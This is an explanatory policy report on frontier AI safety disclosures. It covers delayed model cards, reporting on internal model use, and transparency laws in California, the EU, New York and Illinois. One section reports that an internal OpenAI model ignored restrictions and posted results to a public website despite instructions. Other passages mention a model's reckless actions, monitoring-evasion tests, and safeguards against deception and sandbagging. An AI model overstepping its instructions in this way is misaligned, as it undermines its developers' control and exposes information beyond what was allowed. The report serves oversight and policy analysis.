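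Google's statements don't settle this. Its spokesperson said that tests before the release had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Assurance evaluations are checks by Google staff outside the team that built the model. The spokesperson did not mention the dangerous-capability tests, but the word "including" means the list may be incomplete.

The fuller card suggests that Google may not have thought it necessary to finish its evaluations before releasing the model. Its framework assumes that capabilities grow gradually. Suppose the critical level is solving 80% of a set of hacking tasks and the alert threshold is 60%. If one model solves 40%, Google would assume that no model it develops before the next scheduled tests will jump past 80%. Google wrote in the card that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach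 the critical levels.

The assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed below every critical level. But the model reached the cyber alert threshold, which used up part of the safety margin, and Google's customers learned this only after the model was in wide use. The framework also calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in capability. Google was advertising a large lead over its competitors, so it had some reason to check for such a jump before the launch.

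### What the promises required

The first promise at issue comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which Google and other companies agreed to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public within the promise's scope. Each report was supposed to cover the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

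The promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Google could hardly argue that this excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it advertised the model as the best. In Google's own table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ahead on SWE-bench Verified, by 70.3% to 63.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was ahead on factual questions, but the word "overall" allows for such exceptions. The commitments also still applied after the change of president, because the companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues.

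Google made the second promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it and to publicly report its capabilities and limitations. They also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" were involved in assessing the risks.

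Neither document required a report on launch day. The Seoul text set a deadline for assessing risks but not for publishing the results. The White House text set no deadline for its reports, so a lawyer could argue that a card published after 22 days, or even a year, kept the promise. But the commitment was meant to ensure that users understood the limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". Accepting such delays defeats that purpose, because people could use a model for a month without a report.

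The accusation about outside testers is stronger, though it also depends on interpretation. The Seoul commitment could be read as requiring a company to explain only its general approach to outside testing, not who tested each model. The UK government summarised the agreement at the time as promising transparency on companies' "approaches" to safety. The commitment's phrase "if at all" also allowed Google to answer that no government had been involved. But Google gave journalists no answer when they asked in April, and the first card did not mention outside testers.

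The campaigners at PauseAI draw a similar distinction in their own background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They argue that Google broke only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but explicitly broke its promise about external actors.

Google gave much of the missing information to TIME in August. It had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments. However, the institute received the model only after the launch on 25 March, so its findings could not have affected the decision to launch. If it had found a serious danger, Google would have had to withdraw a model the public was already using.

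### An experiment with millions of users

Doshi's explanation of the missing card would be reasonable for a small trial. She said that an experimental release let Google make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. Google would publish a card at that launch. Such trials can make the final product safer. OpenAI promised a similar early phase, in which volunteers would test models, after it withdrew the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

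But Google had already opened the model to all its free users when she said this. It explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The White House promise applied to "public releases" and made no exception for experimental ones.

Here, too, the experimental model differed little from the finished one. On 16 April Google published a card for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but ran the benchmarks in it on the experimental version from March. In the May card, Google explained that the model it had previously called the Preview was the same as the experimental version. The April card therefore covered a model that people had been using since March under a different label.

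Businesses can take an "experimental" label as a warning not to build an important product on a model that may change without notice, but the label does little to prevent misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one account, and the label won't deter them. A limit on free messages might slow them down, but Google sold larger allowances.

The letter proposed that a model counts as deployed when it is "publicly accessible". The rule is simple, and a company can't avoid it by calling a release something else. It would leave out models that a company uses only internally, and some small public trials would need a full card even though that seems excessive. But a company can easily expand a trial that is open to anyone online, as Google did within a week. The rule would have applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro by its first weekend at the latest.

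### Other launches of 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025. According to TIME, its system card appeared 22 days later, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before release. It gave the newsletter Transformer some information about the tests on request, but most users would not have known to ask.

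OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April with no plans to publish a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. Google's May table supports this, with o3 scoring 69.1% to GPT-4.1's 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 83.3% to 66.3% on the science test GPQA Diamond. The decision was also consistent with the White House promise, which covered only models beyond the existing frontier.

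"Frontier" describes how capable a model is relative to its rivals, so a model that isn't at the frontier may still be able to help someone do serious harm. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the company's limits. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, without a report nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those limits.

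xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July without a system card. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, so it had promised to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too and had chosen Google partly because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. The letter therefore isn't evidence that Google was the worst offender.

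A card published on time can also be inadequate. Meta published one for Llama 4, but Kahn and Nolan describe it as similar in length and detail to Google's first card, and safety experts criticised both.

### Why the first weeks matter

People start to form an opinion of a new model on launch day, when journalists write about it, developers decide whether to try it, and outside researchers choose what to test. Google published benchmark scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch but did not publish a system card until 22 days later. In the meantime, people could compare the model's abilities with those of other models but could not assess Google's evidence about its risks. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat those models on benchmarks, so readers had an obvious reason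 to ask whether it was even closer.

A delay of five weeks is also long compared with the time a version stays current. Google published the dangerous-capability results 34 days after launching the March model, and replaced that model with a new version on 6 May, 42 days after the launch. Users therefore lacked the results for about four fifths of the time that the March version was the latest.

Google relied largely on its March tests of the old version to assess the new one. It reasoned that those results made the May model unlikely to reach the critical levels, and it repeated only some of the cyber tests. The May model solved 22 of 48 tasks on one cyber benchmark, compared with 21 for its predecessor. Reusing the earlier results was sensible because the two versions were so similar, but it also means that a late report on the first version leaves less time to examine the evidence used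 to assess the second.

Outside testers can work without a system card, but they have to guess what the developer has already checked. If security researchers had known about the cyber alert in March, they could have focused on the kinds of attack the model was best at, and businesses would have had more time to prepare. A card is harder to act on once a business has built a product on the model, because switching to another model costs money.

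A rushed card could have contained more errors, because Google's five automated results changed considerably when it improved its tests. No public evidence shows that the delay caused any harm. But Google could have released a short card on launch day that listed the unfinished tests, then updated it, as it did anyway in April and May, or it could have delayed the launch. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the letter, compared the release to selling a car and asking the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison exaggerates the danger Google found, but car buyers do expect the manufacturer to finish safety tests before the sale.

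### Google's cards since then

Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, suggests that the company now publishes more promptly. Its entry for Gemini 3 Pro dates the card's last update to 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model, so the card must have been public by the end of that day. The list also has entries for many smaller models, including separate ones for image and audio versions. In 2025, Bankston worried that Google's plan for one detailed report "per model family" would leave such variants without any safety results of their own.

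Even a card published promptly may leave out important information, as the first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Google's list of cards shows only the date of the latest update, so when that date falls after a launch, readers can't tell whether Google published the card late or published it on time and revised it later. Transparency scores can also ignore timing. For instance, Stanford's assessors would have given OpenAI the same point for its account of GPT-4's data whether the information appeared on launch day or a month later. If developers kept every dated version of a card online next to the model's release date, anyone could calculate the delay.

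## Claude Mythos Preview: disclosure about models used inside a company

Google's delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro began when the public got access to the model, but a company's employees can start using a model much earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic published a system card with the announcement, although it had decided not to offer the model to the general public.

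### What Anthropic published, and who had access

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version became available for internal use on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before making a model widely available to staff, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems.

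Further testing showed that the model was much better at cybersecurity than its predecessors. Anthropic offered it to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Outside testers, including government bodies, also had access.

The card is more than 240 pages long, compared with seven for Google's first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers dangerous capabilities, the model's behaviour, benchmark scores and employees' impressions. Alongside it, Anthropic released a separate assessment of the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions.

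Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also reported rare cases of reckless behaviour. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. Employees were therefore using a more powerful model in this way before Anthropic had published any report on it.

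Anthropic had published a general risk report in February, but the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6. Under the company's safety policy, which took effect the day staff got access to Mythos Preview, such reports are supposed to include internal models that may pose risks beyond those of public ones. Whether the February report should have covered Mythos Preview depends on what Anthropic already knew about the model. Either way, people who read the report in March got a risk assessment that left out Anthropic's most capable model.

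### The case against waiting for release

A launch is a convenient time to require disclosure because developers already test the model and write a card for it then. The main argument against relying on launch disclosure is that some risks begin earlier. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), thieves can steal a model once it exists, employees can misuse it, and the model can pursue goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI accepted the general point in August 2026, when it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

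Another premise, for which there is little evidence, is that a launch deadline leads to rushed work. Companies are in a hurry to release models, so if a report can delay a launch, managers will want it finished on time even if it is poor. Safety researchers may also have to drop more useful work to write it. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card the day after publishing it, partly because it had attributed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 to the new model, but a few small errors in such a long document could have happened without a deadline. A deadline can also help, because it gives a company that wants to launch a strong reason to write the report, whereas Google had no deadline and took 34 days to publish its dangerous-capability results.

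The remaining premise is that a company can avoid a duty that begins at release by delaying the release. Companies may want to delay anyway. Delaney and colleagues expect them to become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit too. Under a rule that applied only to general release, Anthropic would not have had to publish anything about Mythos Preview. California's law is broader. As Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and requires a public report before that happens. The law therefore probably applied to Mythos Preview when the partners received it, but a company could still avoid reporting by not sharing a model with anyone outside the company. In June Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with additional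 safeguards.

It is unclear whether these internal periods are getting longer or shorter. Delaney and colleagues say they have shortened, from about six months for GPT-4 to three weeks of outside safety testing for GPT-5. But, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the three weeks cover only METR's access before the launch. OpenAI staff may have used GPT-5 for much longer.

### Other times to report

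One alternative is to require reports at fixed intervals, such as every three months. No launch would then depend on a report, and the reports could cover models that the company never releases. But a company could start using a model internally just after a report. If reports come every 90 days and internal use begins at a random time, a six-week period of internal use like Mythos Preview's has a 53% chance of containing no report date (1 − 42/90).

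In the meantime, outsiders have to judge the new model by the report on an older one. Like Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, this approach depends on models improving gradually. It suited Mythos Preview poorly, because Anthropic described that model as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases.

Regulators could instead give companies a month after release to report. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have met that deadline, but its dangerous-capability results would have been a few days late. This deadline would reduce the rush but still leave out unreleased models.

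A third possibility is to require a report once an internal model reaches a dangerous capability level or becomes much more capable than the company's public models. This would spare companies from reporting on unimportant models. But existing capability levels are few and far apart, and "much more capable" is hard to define in advance. The company would also usually decide whether its own model qualified.

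Companies differ in how they treat internal use of their models. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, OpenAI said that models at its highest risk level, "Critical", would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. A second company reported no formal risk requirements for internal use, and a third said it required the same effort for internal and external use.

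The strictest option is to require a report before employees may use a model. METR recommended in 2025 that companies at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Publishing a report at that point would again mean rushing it, and would announce a model that the company might not be ready to sell. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took only 24 hours, which suggests that companies may allow little time for a check that delays internal use.

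Delaney and colleagues propose a report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would require a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Combining the two rules seems better than using either alone, because reporting significant changes would have covered Mythos Preview from the start, and the 90-day limit doesn't depend on the company's view of what is significant. Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent changes could still lead companies to rush their reports.

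### What a report on internal use could contain

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by what it does. It might write training code, generate training data or evaluate other models. A model that is also on sale to the public counts if the company uses it for such work. They sort what a developer should disclose into four categories, with several questions in each. The table gives one example from each category:

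| Category | Information to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of the computing used to run models that goes to internal ones | Indicates how fast the company is automating AI research | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Shows where mistakes or sabotage could go unnoticed | A low share may attract criticism from the public or regulators |
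| Safety mitigations | How the company tested whether a model could evade monitoring | Gives evidence that the safeguards work and helps experts find weaknesses | Could expose those weaknesses to attackers |
| Governance | How the company reviews and updates its rules for internal use | Lets outsiders judge whether the rules keep up with the models | May discourage the company from examining itself closely |

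The risk in the last row is that a company required to publish whatever its internal review finds can avoid embarrassment by reviewing less. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential outside reviews as one solution. More generally, they would have companies publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

They would start with four questions: what bad behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process people review. The last question is particularly useful because the answer is a number that a company could report each quarter. If the share reviewed by people fell from 90% to 40%, outsiders would learn that people were checking less of the work that produces the next model, but they would still need to know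 how careful the remaining reviews were.

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much staff time these reports would take. They expect most of the work to come at the beginning, when a company must list its internal models and decide who collects the information. After that, the company could reuse results from its system cards and the confidential reports that new laws require.

### Three gaps in the new laws

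Several recent laws mention internal use. Kwon and Casper examined the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and a proposed US federal law, and found three gaps in how these texts treat it.

The first gap is that scope is often unclear. California and New York, for example, expect a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. The "widespread internal use" of Mythos Preview would probably qualify under any of these definitions, but a small team's trial might not.

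The laws also assume that a model changes little between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be substantially different, although the company considered each change too small to report. Suppose the company reports only changes that improve a model by at least 10%, and the model improves by 2% a week. After twelve weeks it is about 27% better (1.02¹²), but no single change has reached 10%. If the company had to compare each version with the last one it reported, the improvement would pass 10% in the fifth week.

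The third gap is that regulators know much less than the developer and often can't check what it tells them. In California and New York, developers send regulators confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, without the underlying test data. New York also requires large developers to register, so the state knows which companies to watch but not which models they use internally. Few outsiders can contradict a misleading claim about an internal model the way customers and researchers can for a public one.

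Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead regulators, because a false statement would remain on record. That deters developers only if the truth is likely to come out, for instance through an employee or a serious incident.

### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI described such an incident in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It had built a model to work on its own for long periods and allowed limited internal use. The model sometimes ignored restrictions to finish a task. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post results only on an internal channel, but it also submitted them to a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but several outsiders had already seen it and used the idea in their own work.

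OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed some of the earlier situations and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and missed only minor ones, but gave no figures.

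OpenAI did not date the incidents or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate how long they waited for this account. It said only that the pause had ended, with limited access restored, "several weeks" earlier. People had known about the model for about two months, since OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company publicised an achievement before it published information about the risks, though some of the failures may have happened after the mathematical announcement.

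A rule triggered by release would not have required this account, because OpenAI was using the model only internally. California's and New York's rules on "extensive" internal use might not have applied either, since access was limited. But a report before internal use would not have helped much, because the tests available then had missed the problem. The case therefore supports reporting again after employees start using a model, and reporting serious incidents promptly.

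### Do internal models change too fast to report on?

Developers can object that their internal models change every week, so a report would soon be out of date. This is a good reason not to require full testing of every version. Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos Preview, because expert testing for biological risks takes a long time. It ran those tests on an earlier version, then used quicker automated tests to check that the released version had comparable capabilities. A company could do the same between reports, and repeat the slow tests only when the quick ones showed a large change.

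Much of the useful information also changes more slowly than the model does. A company probably doesn't rewrite its rules on access, monitoring and human review every week, and regulators should want to know if it does. Delaney and colleagues suggest that reports can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues would also allow a short update when little has changed since the last full report.

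In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic argued for flexible rules, warning that evaluation methods go out of date within months. That is a reason not to write particular tests into law, but a company can still report regularly on whatever tests it currently uses.

The objection that reports would reveal research plans is stronger. Competitors learn something even from a report that a new model exists, and they could learn more from details of how a company uses its computers. The Mythos Preview card contains an example. The model had improved faster than Anthropic's earlier trend, which raised the question of whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was not, based on interviews with the people who had made the advances. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic called this its most direct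 evidence but said it could not publish the details because they were "research-sensitive".

Anthropic may well be right, but readers have to take its word on one of the most important questions in the card. A confidential report would let someone outside the company check the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Companies could also give regulators information immediately and publish it after a delay, as Charnock and colleagues suggest doing with details of how an internal model relates to public ones. OpenAI's July account shows that a company can describe a failure and how it responded without revealing much about how it built the model.

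METR has tried confidential access on a larger scale. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is more informative than a redacted report alone, because readers learn whether the missing parts would have changed the result. But the work was slow. METR published its findings in May, about two months after the assessment period ended on 16 March, while Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after giving it to its staff.

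## What four laws require developers to publish

Much of what companies have disclosed about their models was voluntary, but several laws now require developers to publish information when they release a model. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. All four laws focus on severe risks, and none requires developers to report benchmark scores fairly or show that a model is useful when they announce it.

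### California's launch-day report

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

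Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It must publish and comply with this framework, which sets out its policy on dangerous capabilities.

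A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control. Flattery like GPT-4o's is outside the definition because its harm is spread across many separate conversations.

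If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to summarise its dangerous-capability results at launch instead of 34 days later. Labelling the model "experimental" would probably not have exempted it. The law exempts giving others a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, and a company might use that exemption for a code-named model on Chatbot Arena, but it would be much harder to apply to an app open to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1, that its other models were better, would not be a valid excuse either, because the law's threshold is based on computing power.

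A fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

A system card can serve as the transparency report, but a far shorter document might also comply because the law sets no minimum level of detail. For example, a company could write one sentence saying that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, that the model stayed below the company's thresholds, and that no outside evaluators took part. That sentence would cover the assessments, the results and the third-party evaluators. The law encourages developers to follow the industry's best practices but doesn't require them to.

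Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments of models they use internally, normally every three months.

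Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that publishes no report breaks the law without risking this fine. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and Anthropic would take in that much in 11 minutes at the annualised $47 billion that Evans reported for it in mid-2026. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the law doesn't specify whether a missing report counts as one violation or as a new one each day.

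### What the European regulator gets and what the public gets

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category based on whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signing it does not conclusively prove compliance, and companies that don't sign can use other methods.

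Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This report is much more demanding than California's. The developer must justify why the model's risks are acceptable, state its safety margins, and name the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must provide all test results relevant to systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

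The developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use these to notice problems, such as a model often failing because its tools were broken. If 40% of the attempts had such a fault, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of five examples showed it (1 − 0.6⁵). If only 2% did, the chance would be about 10%. The AI Office can ask for more examples if five are not enough.

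The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may accept the report up to 15 business days late if it believes the developer is acting in good faith, but the developer must still promptly send an interim version explaining why it judges the risks acceptable. Developers must generally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months and include a dated list of changes.

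The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information, and the Code sets no deadline for the summary. Under these rules, Google would have had to explain to the AI Office, more or less at launch, why it was releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to submit the full report by 15 April 2025. Google could still have made the public wait five weeks for the dangerous-capability results.

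About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews (2025). Meta refused, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code would hold back innovation. Meta still has to comply with the Act. Of the 11 developers whose launches Baack and colleagues studied, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. None of the study's four Chinese developers is listed.

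The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the schedule in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on an independent website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

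### New York copies California, and Illinois adds an audit

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's law. They also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

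Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. It requires a transparency report that closely follows California's, but from 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and examines its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors need proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and must have no financial conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

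Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes stronger whistleblower protection as another way Illinois goes beyond California, citing an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. But California's SB 53 already requires all three, so the audit is the more important difference. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

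| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Placing a model on the EU market, then regular updates | Deployment, as in California | Deploying a new or substantially modified model |
| Main contents | Intended uses; for large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Detailed test results, examples of outputs, reasons for judging the risks acceptable | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus audit findings |
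| Audience | Public; the state for internal use and incidents | AI Office; public gets a summary if necessary | Public and state | Public and state |
| Outside check | None required, but large developers must disclose the extent of any | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall | Up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* | Only the attorney general can enforce it |

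None of the four laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its launch. The developer judges whether its own model is safe enough, and the regulator can intervene later.

### Launch scores and usefulness

A California developer must list a model's intended uses but doesn't have to show that the model performs well at them. It could list programming as an intended use and report no coding score, or report the best score from 27 versions. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their safety frameworks. The ban might cover a misleading score on a hacking test, but almost certainly not one on ARC-AGI-3.

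The EU Code contains rules that would prevent many of the problems with launch scores. Its methods for showing that a result is sound include sufficiently large samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. But these standards apply to tests of systemic risk, so developers could ignore them in a table advertising a model's mathematical ability.

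Lawmakers had a reason to concentrate on risk tests. A company wants a high score in a launch announcement, but a low one on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon. A poor harness can easily lower a score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 without its earlier reasoning. The Code therefore requires developers to try to bring out a model's full abilities in risk tests, but it has no matching rule against exaggerating those abilities to customers.

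Of the four laws, the AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose how useful their models are in practice. Article 53 requires them to give businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This could help a company like Valentine's, which built its security product on other companies' models. However, the information goes to those businesses rather than the public, and the article doesn't require any particular benchmark or evidence that the model saves its users time.

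Consumer-protection law fills part of the gap. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the commission expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. A company that advertised a score it had never obtained would clearly risk legal action. The disputed scores of 2025 and 2026 are harder cases. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra's 99.9%, and Meta labelled its Arena entry "experimental". A regulator would have to show that reasonable customers were still likely to be misled in a way that mattered to their decisions.

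European law also restricts misleading comparisons with a competitor's product. That seems relevant to OpenAI's table, which listed a score Astra achieved using its memory features beside a Claude Opus 5 score from the official harness. But these laws don't generally require a company to publish its unflattering results. They apply to an omission only if it makes the published claims misleading, and a buyer usually can't tell from the published scores whether the company left out worse ones.

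Employees could speak up, but SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone who prepares benchmark tables would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of other legal violations.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a launch as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, saying that it did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

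OpenAI replied that this reading of its framework was wrong, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It also said it had tried to clarify this in the system card.

The defence is plausible but a little awkward, because OpenAI advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks" in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI also says that users can steer the model while it works, and a model can work for hours under supervision and still be unable to pursue a goal of its own for days. But OpenAI's safety argument depends on drawing a line between those two abilities, and the public needs to know where that line is.

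SB 53 made this dispute about wording a legal matter, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects what a company says about its compliance, but it doesn't excuse a failure to comply. OpenAI complied if its own reading is right. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might protect its statements but still leave it liable for the missing safeguards.

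It is also unclear whether a company can use a system card to settle an ambiguity in its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented its explanation as a clarification of what the framework had always meant, and a clarification would not trigger this duty. If regulators accept such clarifications too easily, a company could adjust its promises each time it launches a model.

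The Midas Project's accusation is not an official finding, and the group can't itself sue for the penalty. The law lets the public report serious safety incidents but provides no formal procedure for complaints that a developer broke its own framework. From 2027 the state must publish annual reports on incidents and employees' disclosures, but these will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Unless the attorney general goes to court or announces a decision, outsiders may never learn whether the state agreed with OpenAI.

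### Cost, conflicting laws and weak duties

Anthropic has argued for flexible transparency rules that apply only to the largest developers, and SB 53 largely follows this approach. It requires no particular tests, and a company that already publishes a detailed system card has little to add at launch. But companies can test different things and report them differently, so their risk reports can be as hard to compare as their benchmark tables.

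The industry's objection about cost is stronger for some duties than for others. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Illinois also accepts a system card, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The main new expense for the major developers is the audit. Smaller developers have less to publish under the state laws, and the EU Code lets small and medium-sized companies send less detailed reports.

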